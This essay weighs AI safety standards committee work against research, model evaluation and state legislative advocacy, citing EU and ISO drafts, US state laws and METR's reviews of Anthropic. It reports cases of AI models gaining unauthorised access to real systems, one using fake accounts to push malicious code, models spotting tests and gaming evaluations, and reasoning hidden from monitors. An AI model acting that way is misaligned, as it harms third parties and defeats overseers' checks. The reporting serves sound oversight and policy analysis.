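| Document | Published? | Covers frontier models? | Does a law or auditor refer to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Yes | Only as part of a high-risk system | Yes, under the AI Act |
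| EN 18228, risk management | No, a draft | Only as part of a high-risk system | Not until the Commission cites it |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, benchmarking and red teaming | No, an early draft | Yes, when text goes in and text comes out | Only through general mentions of standards in state laws |
| NIST's zero drafts on documentation and testing | No, drafts | In principle | Only through the same general mentions |
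| A European standard for general-purpose models | No, nobody has requested one | It would | It could, under the AI Act |

### What the current standards cover

CEN-CENELEC opened the project for EN 18228, the risk management standard, on 9 April 2024. If it comes out on 30 March 2027, as forecast, it will have taken just under three years.

The CEN-CENELEC draft takes its method from product safety. Under the draft, the provider of an AI system starts from the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It lists the hazards, estimates how probable and severe each harm is, decides which risks are acceptable, and adds controls for the rest. After the system goes on sale, the provider keeps collecting information and acts on it.

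This suits a hiring tool, whose purpose fits in one sentence. A general-purpose model has no such narrow purpose, and some of the worst risks come from its breadth. The same model that helps a student with chemistry homework might help someone make a weapon. The draft's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models, because JTC 21 took the wording from the AI Act. But the requirements apply to AI systems, and the Commission requested them for high-risk systems.

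A frontier developer could still come under the standard by selling a high-risk product built on its own model. EU legislators expect such products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets bodies that want to certify high-risk systems apply to assess those that are based on general-purpose models or use agentic AI. If a developer's main business is a chatbot or a coding agent, the standard would cover only a small part of its work.

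The scope of a standard can change late in the process. ETUC reported in February 2026 that JTC 21 had finalised the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. Anyone who wants a standard to cover frontier models has to take part when the committee settles the scope, because good drafting in later sections can't make up for leaving those models out.

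ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 comes closer to frontier AI. Singapore proposed it, and IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) describes its subject as standard ways to test generative AI, including benchmarks and red teaming. More than 250 experts discussed it at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026. ISO's abstract describes a narrower scope, covering systems that take a text prompt and return text, and treats safety as one part of quality. Tests designed for that scope could miss much of what an agent does during a day of browsing the web and running code, and extending the document to agents would probably take a separate project.

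The proposed ISO/IEC specification is also moving slowly. It had reached the end of its ballot stage by 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. A year later, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project, although a working group had prepared a draft. NIST's two zero drafts are at an earlier stage, because NIST still has to submit them to a standards body.

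The obvious way to set a standard for frontier models in the EU would be to write a European harmonised standard for them. The AI Act requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", and this duty extends to general-purpose models "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that, as of October 2026, more than two years after the Act became law, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

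The Commission is deliberately delaying to see how the voluntary code of practice works first (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*). Bertuzzi expected companies to wait until at least 2030 for legal certainty, which now looks optimistic. At the usual pace for standards that support EU laws, work that began in January 2027 would produce a standard between late 2031 and early 2033. The Commission has proposed cutting the average time from six years to four (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). That would bring the date forward to about the start of 2031.

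### How laws refer to standards

The EU's presumption of conformity rewards a company for following a particular standard. American state laws mostly refer to standards in general terms, and what they require of a company depends heavily on the exact verbs.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* applies its main duties to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, implement and publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because the developer only has to describe its approach, it could presumably comply by explaining that it finds most existing standards unsuitable. It could also point to ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard for AI management systems, and change very little.

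But because the clause uses the word "implement", a developer that writes that it will follow a particular testing standard has to do so. If several developers named the same standard in their frameworks, it would be close to a legal requirement for them until they rewrote the frameworks.

SB 53 mentions standards in a second place. Every year, California's Department of Technology advises the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Under the test quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definitions should reflect, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards". An expert who wrote a good definition into an ISO vocabulary could therefore affect which companies the law covers, without any new legislation on standards.

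Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to meet the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. Companies would then have to comply with standards rather than only describe their practices, which would make a seat on the relevant standards committee far more valuable.

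New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, instead required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A legal test of reasonableness creates demand for standards even if the law doesn't mention them, because a court needs something to compare the company's conduct with. The state laws have since grown more alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls those of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all three states. New York's version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

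The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state modelled it on the other two laws but also required large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, which neither of the others does (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says that the audits are annual and that the bill sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. It also says that a developer's framework must address, among other things, risk assessment, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

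The audits probably create more demand for standards than any clause that mentions standards. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. An auditor can easily confirm that the developer ran a test. To judge whether the test was any good, the auditor needs agreed criteria, such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. If no standard provides these criteria, each auditor will have to improvise them, and auditors may keep using the ones they settle on in 2028.

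That leaves a little over a year. A new ISO project on the default 36-month path would finish around the end of 2029, two years after developers' audit duty begins. A short specification written outside the committees could be ready in time, and a standards body could take it up later.

### How late standards delayed the AI Act

In Europe, late standards delayed the law itself. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that date with two later ones:

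- 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices

The first group gained sixteen months, and the second, whose duties had been due to start in August 2027, gained a year. EU legislators give their reasons in the recitals. They blame the late standards, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, and conclude that companies would face much higher costs without these in place.

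The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers new units of the same model. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

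Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In Raposo's view, the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only bought itself time. That time may still be useful to JTC 21. The Commission cited the quality management standard about three months after it was adopted. If the risk management standard comes out in March 2027 and is cited as quickly, companies will have about five months to use it before the duties begin. Another delay as long as the one it has already had would use up those five months.

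None of these dates affect the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No harmonised standard existed for their models, so regulators can evidently put pressure on frontier developers without one. A standard would make it clearer what counts as compliance, which would help the companies at least as much as the regulators.

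### Whether compliance makes models safer

For a standard to change what a developer does, the developer has to expect that someone will check compliance. A standard that nobody checks will mostly affect companies that were already careful. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most had the institutions in place but were weaker on technical evaluation and on verifying compliance, and fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. The assessment may understate what some governments can do, because it depends on what they publish.

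Fines add a little pressure. Illinois can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company that earns 500 million dollars a year in revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 percent of that. A bad audit result that customers and journalists can read may well worry the company more.

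Even full compliance might do little for safety. The draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it does not specify acceptable risk levels, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different chances of harm. Leaving the levels open is sensible for a standard that has to cover thousands of different products. But for a frontier model, the developer and its critics are most likely to disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the standard would let the developer decide.

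Testing is harder to standardise. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A standard that fixed one test procedure for several years would give developers time to train models that do well on it, whether or not the models were safer. It might also give a regulator a reason not to check further. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring the tester to check and report whether the model recognised the test.

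### Standards and AI timelines

The value of a standard also depends on when it arrives. METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

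At that rate, the time horizon would double ten times during the three years it takes to produce a standard. It would grow 1,024-fold, from 27 hours to about 27,600, or 15 person-years. Trends this steep may well not last that long. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would grow 32-fold, to 864 hours, or nearly half a person-year.

Drafters can allow for this when they word a clause. They could require agents to be tested on the longest tasks they can complete half the time. That requirement would keep pace with the models, though someone would have to keep building new tasks. A test fixed at eight-hour tasks would already be too easy for the best models.

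Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, said AI that can replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, along with about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts concern somewhat different milestones, but that doesn't come close to explaining the gap between 2027 and 2040.

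Suppose a committee starts work in January 2027 on a standard for controlling AI systems that do research, and publishes it in January 2030. The standard was meant for the period leading up to AI that can replace the best researchers, while developers are still deciding how to supervise such systems.

If that AI arrives in December 2027, the standard comes out two years too late. Developers will have made the important decisions without it, possibly with advice from AI systems that the committee did not anticipate. If the AI arrives in 2040, the standard comes out ten years early, which gives auditors time to learn it and the committee time to revise it three times at the same pace before it matters most.

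A person deciding whether to join can multiply the value of a standard that arrives in time by the chance that it will. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that the crucial period comes after January 2030 should count only a quarter of that value, while someone with Erdil's views might count four-fifths. The European route for general-purpose models is slower, so both would need to discount it further.

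### Revision and early text

Supporters of standards work reasonably reply that a standard does not have to be final to be useful. Committees can revise it as models change, and others can use it while it is still a draft.

Revising a standard may not help quickly. When a standard refers to a dated edition of another document, only that edition applies, so later improvements have no effect until someone updates the reference. The Commission's citation of the quality management standard also covers only the 2026 edition. A new edition would have to go through the committee and then the Commission's check before it carried a presumption of conformity. That delay may be tolerable for quality management, but it is a poor fit for tests of dangerous capabilities, which can go out of date within months.

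The case for early text is stronger, and Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, shows how it might work. Developers' safety frameworks often define their risk thresholds loosely, so two observers can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. Pistillo proposes a shared list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, before a model could systematically deceive its developers, it would need several simpler abilities that researchers can test for separately. Standards bodies would agree on the list and update it regularly, and safety frameworks and future laws could then refer to it.

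Frontier developers could carry out the first stage of the plan without a standards body, by building a preliminary consensus through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Pistillo thought in January 2025 that they could begin immediately. If they did, the list could influence how companies test their models years before ISO published anything. But the companies would write the first version themselves, and later committees tend to start from existing text.

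Standards do draw on early technical work. Two published international standards on AI testing cite benchmarks from the consortium MLCommons as examples of standardised methods, and MLCommons is now also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 42119-8. The benchmarks came first and were useful on their own, so their developers didn't have to rely on a committee finishing in time.

The Commission's October proposal would make early standards text more valuable in Europe. The Brussels Times reports that companies could use interim outputs from standards bodies to support claims that they comply with the law, and that the rules would allow wider use of technical specifications written elsewhere. Legislators have not yet agreed to any of this. If they do, an expert with short AI timelines would have more reason to write a specification in six months than to join a three-year project, and the specification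 could still carry some legal weight.

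## Technical research and model evaluation as alternatives

Safety research inside an AI developer can go from a stated goal to a working system in less than a year, and an outside evaluator can publish an assessment of a developer's models within weeks. A standard takes several times as long. But plenty of research never affects a released model, and evaluators see only what a developer lets them see. A comparison of these jobs with serving on a standards committee should therefore consider how often they succeed as well as how fast.

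### How long research takes to reach a model

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a goal for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. It already paid hundreds of outsiders to report them through a bug bounty. By 1 January 2027 it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together against its filters for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, seven and a half months after setting it.

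Conditions were close to ideal because the researchers had a technical approach in mind from the start and a clear measure of success, and their employer owned the filters. Someone outside the company would also have had to persuade it to use the result.

Interpretability has taken much longer to produce useful results. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to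 be the main defence.

The change was also a response to newer models. Many monitors check the reasoning a model writes down, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Those monitors will probably miss more as models improve, so developers need tools that look inside the model.

Google DeepMind's team had changed course a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress on current models. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named an Anthropic project as an influence. Researchers there had used interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when its safety was being tested, which matters to anyone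 deciding whether to trust the results.

Two of the best-equipped teams in the field therefore decided, a year apart, that explaining models completely was not the best use of their time. This suggests that a year of research won't necessarily make deployed models safer. It is weaker evidence against basic research in general, because the practical tools probably owe something to the earlier work, and a team that judges projects by their results after 18 months will neglect those that need five years. But AI is advancing so fast that the value of a five-year project has to be discounted for arriving late, just as a standard's does.

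Nobody appears to have counted how many safety papers change a released model. A researcher can get a rough figure by checking how many of the last ten projects from the group they would join were used by a developer.

Results also spread slowly between companies, so a good method may protect only one company's models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be.

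### Who would do the research instead

If a researcher joins a standards committee, someone else may do the research they would have done. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, and its admission rate is close to Harvard's, according to Transformer. Other fellowships in AI safety and governance get thousands of applicants for a few dozen places at most.

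Suppose a programme has 40 places and ranks its applicants correctly. If someone it has admitted leaves for a standards committee, the 41st applicant takes their place, so the field loses only the difference between the two people's research output. If the 40th applicant would produce 1.00 useful results in a year and the 41st would produce 0.98, the field loses 0.02 results when the 40th leaves. If the best applicant would produce five, it loses 4.02 when that person leaves. A rejected applicant who joins a committee does not reduce research output, unless they would otherwise have done research outside the programme.

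Differences between applicants are hard to judge, because no programme ranks people perfectly and a large pool of applications may contain few strong ones. Even so, an average applicant who gives up a year of research sacrifices much less than the importance of the research would suggest, because others are competing for the same places.

This does not apply to leading researchers, partly because they create places for others. If a mentor who supervises four fellows leaves for a year, the field loses the mentor's research and perhaps four fellowship places, and the 41st applicant can't replace either.

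Some people who have moved from research into running programmes argue that the shortage is now in jobs such as research management, which attract far fewer applicants. Readers of one such argument asked for figures and suspected that these jobs might be just as competitive, since people without a technical background can apply. Standards work could have a similar shortage, but national standards bodies don't seem to publish how many people want a seat. The quickest check is to ask the national body whether it has any candidates.

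### Nine things one researcher would rather do

A researcher at ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR, once listed nine projects they would pursue if they were not working on safety standards. Only one of them, ambitious interpretability, was mainly a matter of doing experiments. The others were:

- turning other people's rough results into proper papers
- designing concrete projects and research agendas
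- easing bottlenecks at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving
- raising more money from other sources
- running the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports independent work
- bringing senior researchers into the field
- extending mentoring programmes
- writing blog posts

Going by the list, this researcher's best alternative to standards work might have been helping ten other people with their experiments. The opportunity cost could therefore have been higher than the year of experiments that a researcher on a committee is usually assumed to give up. The researcher still chose the standards work, which suggests that they thought it at least as valuable, for them and at that time. But they did it at an organisation that tested models, so their choice doesn't tell us much about the value of a seat at ISO.

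One item, ambitious interpretability, has aged badly, because the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from roughly that kind of work. Someone who turned down a seat on a standards committee to work on it might now think the seat would have been no worse a choice.

### When AI does more of the research

Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list of complaints about the company that includes this figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was ordinary business.

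At first, this makes a researcher's time more valuable. If AI does a share *f* of the work and supervision takes no time, the same human hours produce 1/(1 − *f*) times as much research. At 26 percent, that is 1.35 times as much, and at 90 percent it would be ten times. Supervision does take time, so the real gain is smaller.

Once AI can do the remaining share too, the value of an extra human hour falls sharply. A result that AI could easily produce in 2028 is worth a year of someone's work in 2027 only if having it early matters, which it sometimes does. For example, developers need to know whether they can trust AI systems with safety research before they hand it over.

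Some research will be automated later than the rest. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that AI agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. This already applies to engineers who make code run faster. A researcher who decides what a safety test should measure has no such easy check, so their time should stay valuable for longer.

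The same reasoning somewhat favours committee work, because persuading experts is hard to automate and the rules require a person to attend. But faster AI research also means that standards are needed sooner. A researcher who expects AI to take over their job in two years would give up little research after that by joining a committee, but should also doubt that a three-year committee project will finish soon enough to help.

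### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best recent example of model evaluation is METR's work on Anthropic's risk report, which Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report was 186 pages long, and in it Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

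METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, a little over nine weeks later. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They wrote that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the reviewers are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve.

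The reviewers based these conclusions only on the internal version of the report, in what they called a relatively lightweight review. The review was still useful because the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

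The review would have taken just over half a person-year if all three had worked on nothing else from the day the report came out, and it probably took much less. By comparison, the half-time delegate in the cost sheet above spends 1.5 person-years on one standard.

Access improved that same month, but not because of the review, which appeared five days after Anthropic announced the change. Six METR staff would get almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis (Akinai 2026, in Japanese).

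The first results came on 5 November. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

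Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR may have hastened the announcement, but no one knows how much difference it made.

### What evaluators have changed

Earlier reviews had led Anthropic to rewrite documents. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. By May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's planned changes and expected the public version to include them. A better-argued report helps outsiders but doesn't make the models safer by itself.

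Another episode is better evidence that evaluators make a difference. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

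Anthropic might have found the fourth incident without METR, but its own search had already missed it. METR's counterfactual contribution therefore looks large, and METR only had to ask for the files.

Evaluators also inform lawmakers. On 30 September 2026, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators wanted to know what AI agents had done, so a standards committee delegate with a half-finished draft would have had less to offer.

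### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models itself. In one exercise, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. For example, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

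AISI published a report on 4 August 2026 and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic published its own investigation on 23 October, alongside an independent one from AISI. The public learned how a leading model behaved with its safeguards off, and a government tester changed its methods, all in under twelve weeks, which is faster than any standards committee works.

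The exercise also caused some of the harm it was meant to help prevent, so an evaluator who counts only the benefits of testing will overestimate the value of a year of it.

### Access by permission

Evaluators depend on developers for almost everything they see. METR's access to Anthropic has changed with each agreement. For a pilot in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A year later, the reviewers of the misalignment section had only the internal report.

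METR had near-employee access, but outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning behind its published verdict on trust. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and describes what is missing where it can.

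Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company to be independent. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

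Gyges is right about authority, but the work can still be useful. METR has published unwelcome conclusions, and the search for its transcripts turned up an incident. Voluntary access has also extended beyond one company, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all taking part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But an evaluator planning to spend five years on this should allow for the possibility of a developer ending the arrangement after a bad review. The Illinois audits will make some access compulsory from 2028.

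Models are also getting better at recognising tests, an obstacle that no contract can remove. METR raised this concern about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI could not agree on whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

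Tools for reading a model's internal activity might settle that disagreement, but more testing of the same kind won't. Adding an interpretability researcher could therefore improve evaluation more than adding another evaluator.

### What committees need from researchers

Research, evaluation and standards work also depend on each other, since a committee can only standardise a method that someone has developed. Cotra argues that researchers still have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to check. Cotra wants shared technical standards enforced across the industry, but thinks evaluators first need to produce and publish far more evidence. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and so has a professional interest in this conclusion, but the review of Anthropic's risk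 report supports it.

Suppose a new safety test has a 20 percent chance of being ready in time and, if it is ready, a 50 percent chance of getting into a standard. The chance of both is then 10 percent. If a person-year of work can raise either of the first two figures by ten percentage points, a year of research raises the chance of both to 15 percent, while a year on the standards committee raises it to only 12 percent.

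For a mature test, a year on the standards committee helps more than another year of research. If a test has an 80 percent chance of being ready and a 20 percent chance of getting into a standard if it is ready, its overall chance of adoption is 16 percent. Another year of research raises that to 18 percent, while a year on the committee raises it to 24 percent.

Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed to the risk. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A committee can reduce the danger of entrenching bad measures by standardising how testers report their methods and results before it standardises the tests. A common reporting format would also help researchers find out which tests work.

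Committees can help researchers in return by spreading their methods. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks protects Anthropic's models, but its competitors have no duty to build one. A standard could spread such a method to companies that would never have developed it, if it described the method well enough to copy and was backed by a law or an auditor. An expert in red teaming could take the method to ISO/IEC, whose series on AI testing has a part on red teaming, TS 42119-7. Experts in loss of control would probably do more for a future committee by continuing their laboratory research.

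## Legislative advocacy as an alternative

California's SB 53 took effect about a year after a state senator introduced it, while a standard that supports an EU law takes three to four times as long just to draft. But a bill can fail completely at the last step, as SB 53's predecessor did when the governor vetoed it.

| Bill | Start to force | Safety organisations | Main opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
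| SB 1047, California | Introduced February 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice | Industry associations, most frontier developers | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | About 12 months | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project | Business groups | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | About 22 months | No official list | Technology companies and investors | Law, after a rewrite |
| SB 315, Illinois | About 9 months from an April 2026 hearing, 21 for the audits | Secure AI Project | TechNet, the Trump administration | Law |

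Three of these four bills succeeded, but they are the best-known ones, and most bills never get this far. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) reports that dozens of bills ran out of time on the night the legislature finished its 2025 session. Several AI bills came close that session, but only the RAISE Act passed.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In California an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The blog Astral Codex Ten credits them with many of the bill's specifics and much of its support. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, having put forward a precursor in September 2023. SB 1047 would have required developers of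 the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm.

California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August, Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill on industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic was heavily involved in the changes, and that one result was that the state could punish a developer only if its model harmed the public. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16. When it returned to the Senate, nine senators voted against it, up from one in May.

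Industry lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom's office heavily during the month he had to decide on SB 1047, according to KQED. He vetoed the bill on 29 September. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The sponsors had given up several provisions, and the bill still did not become law.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill's supporters still had a text, a coalition and a willing senator. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), three organisations said the supporters would continue working on AI safety legislation.

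### SB 53 and what it lost

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored it again, this time with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic supported it. A California State Assembly committee analysis from that September lists what legislators had cut or narrowed:

- The maximum penalty fell from 10 million dollars to 1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
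- Some kinds of incident would count only if they caused actual harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They would send confidential summaries to the state instead.

The last cut may matter most for safety, because developers often use stronger models internally than any they have released. Outside researchers who want to check those assessments can't see them.

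Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. That year understates how long the work took, because advocates had already spent a year on the earlier bills. About 28 months passed between the precursor bill in September 2023 and SB 53 taking effect, which is still less time than an EU standard usually takes to draft.

### New York copies California

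State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. New York's bill records don't list outside sponsors as California's do, so it is hard to tell how much of the work safety organisations did. The legislature finished voting on 12 June, and Governor Kathy Hochul's decision came six months later.

Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with language copied almost word for word from California's SB 53 (City & State New York, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). After negotiations, she signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments became law on 27 March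 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, and the penalties came down. They also lost a rule that would have covered developers based on computing costs. The final version uses revenue instead, which misses some Chinese developers, as well as companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little.

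In return, they won a new state office to oversee AI and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. They also changed a verb in Hochul's proposal, so that a developer's safety plan must explain how it will "handle" risks rather than "approach" them. Legislators evidently argue over single words, as standards committees do, but legislators tend to settle the argument sooner.

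California's text had already become weaker after pressure from developers when Hochul used it as the starting point in New York. An advocate who loses a clause in the first state may therefore lose it in the next one too, so a year spent on the first bill of its kind can be worth much more than a year on the fourth.

### Illinois adds audits

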